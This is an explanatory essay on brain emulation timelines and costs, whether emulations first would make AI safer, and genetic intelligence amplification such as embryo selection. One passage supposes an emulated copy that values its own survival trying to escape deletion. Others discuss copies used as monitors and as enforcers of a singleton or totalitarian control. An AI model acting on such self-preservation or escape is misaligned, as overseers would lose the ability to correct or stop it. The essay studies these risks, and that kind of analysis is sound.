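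There are also virtual flies that walk and fly, and they are easy to mistake for emulations. For one of the best, engineers trained an artificial network to imitate the movements of real flies, using none of the fly's own wiring. Joining a wiring-based brain model to such a body can produce very lifelike behaviour, even if a separately trained controller directs most of the movement. Judging whether a fly has been emulated therefore requires knowing what controls its legs. Schons wrote in 2026 that no existing model had all the necessary parts, and expected an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain to take another three to eight years.

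### The shortage of data

The three-page overview *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. The shortage is worst for recordings of neural activity. For example, researchers used recordings from 284 worms to train networks to predict the animals' neural activity about 15 seconds ahead. They estimated from how quickly errors fell with more data that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

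In larger animals the gap is enormous. A neuron can fire many times a second, so Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements per neuron per second. For a mouse that comes to

$$70 \text{ million} \times 200 = 14 \text{ billion}$$

measurements per second. The largest recordings cover about a million mouse neurons twice a second, which is 2 million measurements, or 7,000 times too few. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace it would take 55 years to record a whole mouse brain and about a century to record a human one.

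Even that depends on the trend continuing, which physics may prevent. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can image individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper but damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

Human emulation will therefore probably depend on predicting what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which researchers can study in dead tissue for as long as they like. Researchers plan to learn how structure relates to activity in flies and fish, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to mice and people. Nobody knows how well it would carry over. If it doesn't, a complete human wiring diagram would show the brain's anatomy but wouldn't be enough to emulate it.

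### What a wiring diagram costs

Wiring diagrams have become much cheaper. The first one for a worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or roughly $5 million for 300 neurons. The recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, or around $10 million for a whole larval brain. The three-page overview projects about $1 per neuron by 2030.

How cheap is cheap enough? The overview uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. These work out as

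$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{70 \text{ million}} \approx \$14 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\$100 \text{ billion}}{86 \text{ billion}} \approx \$1.16$$

per neuron. So a human map could cost a hundred times as much as a mouse map and still require each neuron to be about twelve times cheaper.

Fish neurons are also smaller and simpler than mammalian ones. Correcting the trace of a single large neuron from a mouse's cortex can take 40 hours, which is why a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, made a mouse map look hopeless. According to Schons, the Trust expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project to take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion", so the proofreading estimate was very uncertain even then.

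Two years later, researchers at Google introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many possible ways of joining pieces of neurons and then identifies which results look like real neurons. It reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Dividing the Trust's proofreading estimate by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million. Adding imaging would bring the total to about $280 million to $550 million, or $4 to $8 per neuron, which is below the $14 target.

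A second calculation gives a similar answer. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a 450-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 6.7 million hours and cost $67 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders earn.

These estimates may be too optimistic, because the 84-fold gain comes from one set of high-quality images, and worse images would need more correction. But proofreading no longer looks like a reason to think a mouse map is impossible. Schons thinks that PATHFINDER, tissue expansion and a method that gives each neuron its own colour code could together make a mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million.

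Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse brain map by a thousand to estimate that the first human one would cost about $100 billion. In the same essay, Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions, though an emulation needs much more than a map. Both estimates can be right only if costs keep falling for decades.

### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky gave a general reason to expect AI before uploads in his 2008 chapter on AI risk. Uploading a person and then upgrading the upload would require powerful tools and a detailed knowledge of how brains work. Anyone who had these would find it easier to build an AI with them, because an AI's designers don't have to preserve a particular person at every step.

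Yudkowsky compared the two projects to building a 747 and enlarging a bird. Building an airliner from scratch is hard. It would be harder still to enlarge a living bird by stages until it was as big and as fast as a 747, without killing it or making it miserable. He thought it would be easier to build the 747 first and then have the 747 upgrade the bird.

The comparison fits upgrading a brain much better than copying one. Copying a bird exactly doesn't require solving the problems of building a giant one. An emulated person wouldn't need to be smarter than the original to be useful, since their owners could copy them or run them faster. So the argument gives less reason to expect AI before the first emulation than before the first *improved* emulation.

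The requirement to keep the bird alive is also weaker for software. A patient may never recover from a surgeon's mistake, but someone who edits an emulation can save a copy beforehand and restore it if the edit goes wrong. This makes experiments far easier, although the edited copy might still suffer. The requirement applies in full to attempts to make living people smarter.

A more important premise is that the knowledge needed to copy a brain would be enough to build an AI. This is clearly wrong in one respect, because a wiring diagram can be accurate without explaining how the brain works. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and the fly's since 2024, and engineers haven't learned how to build general AI from either. If emulation mostly required scanning at a large enough scale, it could succeed without producing much insight that AI engineers could use.

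But a map isn't enough for emulation either. Researchers must also learn how neurons respond to one another and how experience changes them, and that knowledge *would* be useful to engineers. Once engineers knew how synapses learn, they could build a network with similar rules and skip the scanning. The network wouldn't need anybody's memories, and engineers could leave out any biological detail that didn't matter for thinking.

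The likely path to emulation supports Yudkowsky here. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic human brains without anyone's memories or personality. If such an emulation could think, it would be a brain-inspired AI rather than an uploaded person, so researchers on this path would probably build that kind of AI before they could upload anyone in particular.

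Yudkowsky's conclusion looks right so far, though not mainly for the reason he gave. The AI systems of 2026 use networks loosely inspired by neurons, but their abilities come from training on huge amounts of text and other data, not from brain-scanning tools. AI has instead helped neuroscience, including work towards brain emulation. Software that learned to recognise neurons has removed much of the cost of mapping them.

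### When human emulation might arrive

Schons gives dates but describes them as guesses informed by trends and conversations with experts. The optimistic forecast is that, if a fly or fish emulation succeeds first, a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation as late as the 2090s. These dates are for generic brains, and a copy of a particular person would presumably come later.

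Shane Legg's forecast puts general AI in about the early 2030s, some 15 years before even the optimistic date for a human emulation. The expert panel that gave only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 leaves more room for emulation to win. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a human emulation by 2050, and that the two dates are independent. The chance that an emulation exists by then and AGI doesn't is

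$$0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$$

The true figure is probably lower, because the dates aren't independent. If AI progress were slow enough to delay AGI past 2050, researchers would also have less AI help with mapping brains. The panel's AGI also has to beat strong professionals in every office occupation, a much higher bar than this report sets for general AI.

More money could bring emulation sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, so the field is far from the limits of what more effort could achieve. But later stages depend on earlier ones. It would be reckless to spend tens of billions on scanning a human brain before an emulated mouse had shown that the scans contained the right information, because researchers might destroy the brain and only then discover that they should have labelled another protein.

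### How much AI could speed it up

If general AI comes first, it could help build emulations by tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing better simulations. The computer work might then take very little time. Schons doubts that this would transform the whole timetable, because much of the remaining work is handling tissue, and its speed depends on chemistry and physics.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which is 80 microscope-years. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres is 2,400 times as large and would take 192,000 microscope-years. Scanning alone would therefore require 192,000 of these microscopes to finish in one year, and each costs between half a million and ten million dollars.

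Tissue expansion offers a better route. One team has used it to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours with an ordinary light microscope, in enough detail to trace every neuron. At that speed, a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. A different kind of light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but its images are too coarse for tracing. If engineers could combine that speed with the finer detail, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. The faster microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them, enough to finish the scan in a year, would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. A government or a large company could afford that, and AI might well help design the instrument.

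The other steps would add time. Neurons grown in a dish take weeks or months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change. A mouse emulation would have to behave like a mouse long enough to show that its memory worked. Suppose, optimistically, that learning the rules took six months, scanning and testing a mouse took four, and scanning a human took a year. The first human emulation would then arrive 22 months after general AI, or 26 months after if the mouse emulation failed once and researchers had to repeat that stage.

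Two years is very quick for a project that might otherwise take until the 2090s, but AI would keep improving during that time. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 45-fold in 22 months.

Emulations would also be expensive to run at first. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors, and would still run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor per hour, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour. This cost would be higher with more realistic neurons and would fall with better chips and software.

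A human emulation is therefore unlikely to arrive before general AI unless AI development stalls or people hold it back for about 15 years or more. A shorter delay might be enough if it began after general AI arrived and people used that AI to build the emulations.

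## Whether emulating brains first would make AI safer

Emulated people might make AI safer, which would be a reason to delay AI until they exist. Many early researchers thought they would. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach general AI.

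The case for emulating brains first has three premises. A faithful copy of a person would have that person's values, so nobody would need to work out how to put human values into a machine. Its owners could run it quickly or in many copies, so it could do a lot of alignment research in a short time. And people have long experience of what humans can and can't do, whereas a newly designed AI might have unexpected abilities.

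The first premise was a stronger reason to emulate brains first when the alternative was a program with hand-written goals. Language models now learn what fairness is from text, but most people both know what it is and care about it, so emulation keeps part of its advantage.

### Whether a copy would keep its values

A brain emulation may need to be more accurate to preserve the person's values than to do useful work, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), part of her reading guide to Bostrom's book. An emulated accountant who had lost all sense of guilt might still add up correctly, and a company might not notice the difference for years.

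Small chemical changes affect how people feel and think. Some antidepressants alter emotional reactions, and a variant of a single gene measurably affects cognitive style. If an emulation's synapses changed according to slightly wrong rules, it might at first resemble the original person on a drug they could never stop taking, and then become less like them every month. Daniel Eth is less worried in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), because brains tolerate small disturbances and psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Screening would probably catch an obvious psychopath, but psychologists developed their tests on people with ordinary brains.

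Researchers who couldn't measure everything might also use machine learning to fill the gaps, adjusting the unknown parts until the model behaved sensibly. The trained model might not work the way the person's brain did. It could match a human for half a minute but diverge from human behavior over a week. And if the first emulations combine data from many people, as Schons expects, they won't be copies of any one person whose character someone could vouch for.

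Even a perfect copy, if it ran a thousand times faster than a living brain, would wait almost 17 hours while a friend outside took one minute to answer a question. It would experience a thousand years for every year outside, and nobody knows what a human mind would be like after even two hundred. The company of other fast copies would help with the loneliness, but we still wouldn't know how the copy's mind would change.

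One remedy is to restart the copy regularly from a saved state. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that emulations could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values diverged, and replaced by fresh copies. This should limit drift, but each replacement would lose everything its predecessor had learned except what it had written down. These notes would accumulate, so an alignment researcher who restarted every month would eventually need more than a month to read them.

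Editing a copy to make it more intelligent is riskier still. Shulman expects most such edits to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Owners could keep the more productive ones and delete the rest. But testing whether an edited mathematician has become slightly less bothered by lying is much harder than testing whether she proves theorems faster.

Bostrom suggests trying each enhancement on a few copies while unenhanced ones watch for signs of corruption. The unenhanced copies would be less clever than the ones they were judging, which is also the problem with human oversight of advanced AI. But they would share nearly all the enhanced copies' memories and habits, so they'd have a much better idea of what to look for than humans overseeing an AI. Eth adds that emulations would themselves want to avoid becoming people they didn't wish to be.

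These experiments would have human subjects. Rules to protect them could slow research on motives while work on intelligence continued, or let a less scrupulous team take the lead.

The third premise also becomes doubtful once the emulated brain is edited. People can predict roughly what an ordinary engineer will be able to do next year, but their experience with engineers would not help them much in predicting what one with twice the working memory could do. Developers could in principle design an AI that is easier to understand than an edited brain, though the language models of 2026 are not good examples.

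### Which people would get copied

Values could also change across a population of emulations without changing in any one of them, if the people who were copied most had unusual values.

The economist Robin Hanson describes such a population in *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being short for emulation. He expects wages to fall close to subsistence because people will keep copying emulated workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Most workers would be temporary copies that their owners would delete after a short task. In Hanson's baseline case, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the whole population descends from about 1,000 people and the economy doubles at least once a month, which would make it about 17 million times larger in two years.

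Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thought this picture was too optimistic. He asked on Econlib (2016) why owners wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people if only a tiny sample of humanity would be copied. A month later, also on Econlib (2016), he predicted that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", because living humans would choose whom to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up. An obedient copy might be well aligned with its owner, but it wouldn't bring humanity's values into the machine as the first premise requires.

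Shulman thinks competition would favour emulations that are willing to be deleted. Owners could save an emulation when it is rested and concentrating, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but one that cared about its group's aims would accept deletion because other copies would keep pursuing them. Shulman calls groups of such copies superorganisms.

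If wages are near subsistence, a small advantage is enough for them to take over. Suppose that emulations willing to be deleted start as 1% of the population and multiply by 10% more than the others in each round of copying. The ratio between the two groups after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.1^{\,n}$$

which reaches one after about 48 rounds. If a round took a week, they would be half the population in eleven months.

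Shulman gives an example of how strange a superorganism's values might be. Suppose two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard the loss as routine, because it could rebuild its hardware from the spoils of war and fill it with copies.

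Laws could limit copying, and competition would take time to have an effect. Eth expects public debate to favour ethical people as the first candidates for emulation, though he thinks market forces would presumably matter more later. The first premise is therefore most plausible for a few carefully chosen emulations in their first months, and much less plausible for an unregulated population after several years of competition.

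### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Research on emulation would probably produce brain-inspired AI before a faithful copy of anyone's brain, and Bostrom suspects that brain-inspired AI is the least safe kind. Engineers could copy useful mechanisms without understanding how they worked together, so the result would be harder to align than an AI they had designed entirely themselves. It also wouldn't have human motives by default. Eth agrees, and plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, as designs become messier, and rises steeply only when the copy is close enough to include the person's compassion.

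Some opponents conclude that emulation research does more harm than good by default. Some of the brain's mechanisms are much harder to study than others. Electrical signals that last milliseconds are easier to model than changes in gene activity over several days, and researchers can more easily tell whether a mechanism makes a system more capable than whether it makes the system kinder. So for a long time, researchers could probably reproduce some powerful parts of a brain but not a whole person. AI companies have the money and experience to use those parts first. One company, Flourish, reportedly has $500 million in funding and hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

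A project might try to avoid this by scanning a whole brain and running it without studying how it works. But researchers have to test models of single neurons and small circuits before they can trust a model of all 86 billion neurons. The work would be hard to keep secret, since it would take many specialists decades. Leaving out the rules by which synapses learn would keep the most useful knowledge from AI companies, but an emulation that couldn't form memories would be a poor alignment researcher.

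If a project has a 5% chance of producing a faithful emulation in time and otherwise only speeds up dangerous AI, the benefit of success has to be more than 19 times the harm of failure for the project to do more good than harm on average. The 5% is a guess, but the example shows why promising partial results aren't necessarily good news.

The best reply is that AI engineers can learn much less from wiring diagrams than from models of neurons, so funders could support scanning without supporting modelling. Steven Byrnes has argued that mapping brains looks good for AI safety, and even the opponents partly accept this. Eth recommends developing tiny probes that record inside living brains, since he thinks emulation needs them more than brain-inspired AI does. Funding research selectively can reduce the danger but not remove it, because somebody must eventually learn the rules that turn a map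 into a working mind.

AI has also come a long way without neuroscience. By one rough estimate from 2026, spending $100 million on emulation research would bring general AI only about a day closer, so the harm from speeding up AI looks small. But if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace, emulations are very unlikely to arrive in time to help.

### Two transitions instead of one

Even if researchers produced faithful emulations and nothing worse along the way, people would still have to deal with AI afterwards. Bostrom thinks AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, because its designers don't have to keep the human brain's structure. The emulation-first route therefore has two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AI. The AI-first route has only one, because emulations would add little danger once advanced AI existed.

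Let $p_1$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe and $p_2$ the chance that AI does so later, if civilisation survives the first transition. The total risk is

$$p_1 + (1 - p_1)\,p_2$$

With invented risks of 10% for emulation and 20% for the AI that follows, the total risk is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 28\%$. If building AI directly carried a 30% risk, emulation first would be slightly better. It would lower the risk from AI by a third, but the total risk by only two percentage points.

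How much emulations must lower the risk from AI depends on how high that risk would have been without them. This table keeps the risk from emulation fixed at 10%.

| Risk if AI comes first | Highest later AI risk at which emulation first breaks even | Required reduction in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | All of it |
| 30% | 22% | About a quarter |
| 60% | 56% | About a fourteenth |

Emulation first therefore appeals mainly to pessimists about AI, which is also Bostrom's view.

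The sum leaves out brain-inspired AI. Suppose that an attempt at emulation has a 30% chance of producing brain-inspired AI first, and that this carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. The total becomes

$$0.7 \times 28\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 31.6\%$$

which is worse than building AI directly. With these numbers, the attempt reduces risk only if the chance of the by-product is below one in six.

There are good reasons to think emulations would make the second transition safer. They would be closer to AI in speed and number than living people are, so they could supervise it more easily. Eth adds that fast emulations could give an AI far more feedback about human values than living people could in the same time. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world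 falls by one point every 18 months. But better hardware would speed up emulated people too, so from their point of view computers would stop getting faster.

But emulated engineers could also build AI sooner, and in Hanson's scenario they live in a much more competitive economy than today's. Eth concludes from Hanson's work that most emulations would be more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than living people, but he worries that competition would lead their companies to treat safety measures as luxuries. Even a careful emulated engineer might release an unsafe system if refusing meant not earning enough to keep running.

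Some people have also hoped that emulations would bring change more slowly than AI, leaving more time to correct mistakes. *Superintelligence 27* casts doubt on this, because emulation may be unusually likely to advance abruptly. A partial emulation of a lawyer would be useless to a law firm, but a complete one could be copied to do every lawyer's job there as soon as there was enough hardware.

### Emulated researchers and the time they could gain

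The most ambitious proposal is for a trusted group of emulations to hold AI back while they work on alignment. Salamon uses the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before its nearest rival. If a group with the same lead ran emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Bostrom's version assumes a six-month lead and a speed-up of 100,000 times, which would give them 50,000 years.

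The first emulations would probably be much slower. A detailed brain model has to update about every tenth of a millisecond, and the something like 20,000 processors running it would have to exchange results before each new step. At a thousand times real speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. By a rough estimate, present hardware could run the model at no more than about five times human speed, which turns Salamon's four years into 20.

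That could still be valuable. It would be just enough for a chain of 20 research steps that each take a year, and extra copies could divide up any work that can be done in parallel. But speeding up the researchers doesn't speed up their experiments. To someone thinking a thousand times faster, a month-long training run would seem to last 83 years. The proposal therefore suits the mathematical alignment research Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013 better than the experimental research companies do now.

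It also assumes the group has a good deal of power. The group must keep its lead, prevent anyone from stealing a copy, and stop rivals from building AI if they catch up before the alignment work is finished. In practice, the group would have to become or control what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority that can make the world's most important decisions.

Shulman explains how emulations could make such an authority possible. A government could test one loyal person exhaustively, staff its army and police with copies, and replace each copy before its loyalties changed. There might be one monitor for every other resident. The monitors could enforce either a ban on unsafe AI or what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The method doesn't make the better outcome more likely; that would depend on whom the government copied and who gave the orders.

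In a less frightening version, two rival countries would each supply copies to joint inspection teams. The inspectors could report treaty violations, but would then be reset to a saved state from before the inspection, so they couldn't take military secrets home. Each country would need to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the computers. The two countries would also need enough emulations to inspect everything that mattered, which seems unlikely while each one costs about $40,000 an hour to run.

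If general AI arrives first, emulations could help only if someone had already halted its further development before they existed. They could then help enforce the halt or use the extra time. They would also have to be more useful than living researchers assisted by existing AI, who would cost far less. The case for using emulations would be strongest in work where people trusted a particular person's values more than an AI's.

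An estimate from 2026 calculates what preparing for this situation might be worth. It assumes that a moratorium on AI begins when general AI arrives, that emulations then take $T = 12$ months to build, and that $100 million spent beforehand would bring them forward by $\Delta = 0.3$ months. If the moratorium has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, the early work matters only if the collapse comes in the short interval it saved. The probability of that is roughly

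$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

which is greatest when $h = 1/T$, and is then $\Delta/(eT)$, or about 0.9%. A very stable moratorium would have lasted long enough anyway, and a very fragile one would collapse before the emulations were ready in either case.

The estimate uses 0.3% instead, since real conditions are unlikely to be so favourable. It then allows a 1% chance that the world imposes a moratorium and has a use for emulations, and a 10-percentage-point drop in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. Multiplying these together gives

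$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.000003$$

or three chances in a million for $100 million.

The weakest figure is the 1%, which is itself a product of guesses. If governments agreed on a moratorium and made emulation part of the plan, the figure might be 50%, and the same money would reduce the risk by 150 in a million. The early money also does the most good, since in the same estimate $10 million achieves half as much as $100 million. On these numbers, the case for keeping a small field of specialists going, preferably working on scanning, is stronger than the case for a crash programme to emulate a human before general AI arrives.

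## How far and how soon human intelligence could be raised

Making people smarter avoids the hardest part of brain emulation because it starts from a brain that already works. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks making people smarter is humanity's only way to get safely through the arrival of general AI, compared the methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He dismisses most of them as too weak but expects changing the genes of future children to work. Those children would first have to grow up, which could take longer than building general AI.

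### What IQ measures and leaves out

An IQ test contains several kinds of task, such as finding the next shape in a series, defining words and repeating a list of numbers backwards. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call what the results have in common general cognitive ability. The score shows how a person ranks against other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145.

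These tests leave out much of what Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* counts as intelligence, which is any ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck, including wisdom, creativity and political charisma. He uses IQ anyway, because a trait is hard to increase if nobody can measure it. Even his broad definition excludes kindness and conscientiousness, so a method could make people more intelligent in every sense it covers without making them kinder.

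IQ scores also mean less at the extremes. Benson-Tilsen would like the world to have many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would be that intelligent by chance, and roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so a test designer would have nobody to compare them with.

### Why a small gain changes little

Eliminating lead poisoning would make many children more intelligent, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it should be a priority. But it wouldn't produce anyone more intelligent than today's best mathematicians. If those mathematicians have failed to solve a problem, more people of slightly above-average ability probably won't solve it either. For humanity to solve problems it can't solve now, augmentation must produce people who surpass the best thinkers alive today, or many more people who equal them.

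Suppose a method reaches 100,000 children born in one year, whose average IQ would otherwise be 100. Without it, about three of them would score above 160. If it raised their average by five points, about 12 would. If it raised their average by 50 points and their scores were as spread out as before, about 25,000 would. Of the roughly 130 million other children born that year, only about 4,000 would score above 160, even if the world average were 100.

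This is why Benson-Tilsen concentrates on strong augmentation, meaning gains of 30 to 50 points. *FAQ: why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* adds that weak methods may not be much of a shortcut, because the difficult step is finding a good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone who has such a reason can probably develop the method into a strong one.

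### Drugs, training and implants

Evolution gives us a general reason to doubt that a pill could make people much more intelligent. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. Writers on the subject call this Algernon's law, after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. A drug that raises the level of a natural brain chemical makes the kind of change that could have evolved.

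The law has exceptions. Evolution couldn't use metal wires or radio. It also selected against brains that used too much energy, because they would have been dangerous in a famine. That extra energy use hardly matters to people who have plenty of food.

Benson-Tilsen dismisses smart drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". He gives almost no evidence, though Algernon's law supports his view of drugs. Practising the puzzles in an IQ test raises the score directly, so a higher score after brain training may show only that someone has learned the test. Good sleep can help people do their best thinking more often, but it doesn't raise the limit of what they can work out. These methods are available now, but they aren't candidates for strong augmentation.

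Brain implants could in principle do more. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that fast communication between distant areas matters for intelligence. Surgeons might add more long-distance connections by placing electrodes in several areas and wiring them together.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that a brain implant would need more than a million connections to have a large effect on intelligence, while existing implants have fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes and let a paralysed man control a computer. Trials like this one test whether implants can restore lost abilities, not whether they can make healthy people more intelligent.

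Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with electrodes had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If implants improved at that pace, going from 10,000 connections to a million would take

$$7 \times \log_2 100 \approx 47$$

years, until about 2073. A well-funded company might be faster, but it would also have to solve a medical problem, since present electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

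Nobody knows, also, what program a computer connected to a brain should run to help its neurons think. Connecting two people's brains avoids this problem, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it might take only a hundredth as many connections. But two connected people wouldn't have one mind with twice the capacity, and he isn't sure they would be much better at philosophy than two people talking.

### Editing the genes of adults

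Genes explain about half of the variation in intelligence in twin studies, according to Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*. Benson-Tilsen puts the share above 70%. Thousands of common genetic variants each have a tiny effect, and geneticists add these effects up in a polygenic score to estimate a person's genetic predisposition.

Doctors might one day use gene editors to change many of these variants in an adult's brain cells. It would be hard to get the editors into enough cells, and the editors can damage DNA. The changes would also come late, because many of the relevant genes are active in childhood but not in adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be strong augmentation, but nobody has shown that the method raises human intelligence.

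Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods would be faster in practice, even though they avoid the wait for a child to grow up, which matters if general AI is close. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people who already have them, but someone developing an adult treatment must try it and wait perhaps a year to learn how it affected one volunteer. Each new version could take years to develop. He expects the work to take decades unless there is an enormous project to speed it up.

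### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method already in use. If parents pick the embryo with the highest polygenic score, the expected gain over choosing at random is

$$G = E_n \times s$$

where $s$ is the spread, in IQ points, of the differences the score can predict between embryos from the same parents. $E_n$ is how far the best of $n$ embryos lies above the average, measured in these spreads. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

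Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points. The best of ten would then gain

$$1.54 \times 7.5 \approx 11.5$$

points. With a hundred embryos the gain would be about 19, still well short of strong augmentation.

The spread depends on how well a score predicts differences between siblings. Let $r$ be the number of standard deviations by which ability rises when the score rises by one, comparing siblings only. Siblings have half the genetic variance of the whole population, so

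$$s = \frac{15\,r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A spread of 7.5 requires $r$ to be about 0.71, so the score would have to explain half the variation in IQ, and no such score exists. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used the science of 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit for the best of ten at nine points if geneticists measured only common variants.

Many scores seem more predictive than they are because they also pick up differences between families. Parents with high scores tend to be richer and better educated, and their children may benefit from that whichever genes they inherit. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so these differences don't help in choosing among them. Lin and colleagues measured this effect in British twins, using a score built from published data. Among unrelated young adults $r$ was 0.30, but between non-identical twins it was 0.15.

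Researchers with a commercial score report a much stronger result. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, $r$ was 0.355. The test they used has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results, which hides part of the relationship. Its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability, is about 0.607. Correcting for this gives

$$\frac{0.355}{\sqrt{0.607}} \approx 0.456$$

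The correction is standard, and it makes sense here because parents care more about a child's ability than about the result of one short test. But the researchers kept the details of the score secret, so others can't fully check it. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the researchers disclosed the method.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic of the companies, instead estimates a ceiling from a large study of siblings. In that study, common variants explained 14% of the variation in cognitive test scores, which corresponds to an $r$ of 0.37.

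| Basis for the estimate | $r$ | Spread, $s$ | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Commercial score, corrected for test reliability | 0.456 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| The critic's ceiling | 0.37 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Commercial score, uncorrected | 0.355 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Lin and colleagues, young adults | 0.15 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The company and its critic disagree less than they seem to. The critic's ceiling comes from test results that were not corrected for reliability, and the uncorrected commercial score falls just below it. If the tests in the sibling study were about as unreliable as the one with 13 questions, correcting for this would raise the ceiling to nearly eight points. Lin and colleagues' figure is much lower, partly because they used an older score, and its margin of error runs from about one point to four.

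Most couples would gain less than the table suggests. The critic calls ten healthy embryos "already quite optimistic", and not every embryo becomes a baby. According to *PEStimate*, a paper describing an online calculator, earlier calculations overestimated the benefit of screening for diseases because they ignored failed implantations. If a couple has five embryos, each with a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and tries them from highest score to lowest, the expected gain is about 3.2 points even with the corrected commercial score.

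Parents who also cared about health, and gave equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated health score, would get only about 71% of the possible gain in each. Scores also tend to be weaker for people of non-European descent, because the volunteers in most genetic studies are of European descent. In American children, the commercial score was 66% as strong for African Americans as for European Americans, and 59% as strong for East Asian Americans.

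A gain of six or seven IQ points might matter to a family, but it would be hard to notice in one child. The critic points out that a person's scores on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by eight points on average.

### What companies sell and what the law allows

American companies already offer this service. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the best and the worst embryo, the gain over an average one would be half that, or about seven points, which is close to the corrected figure in the table.

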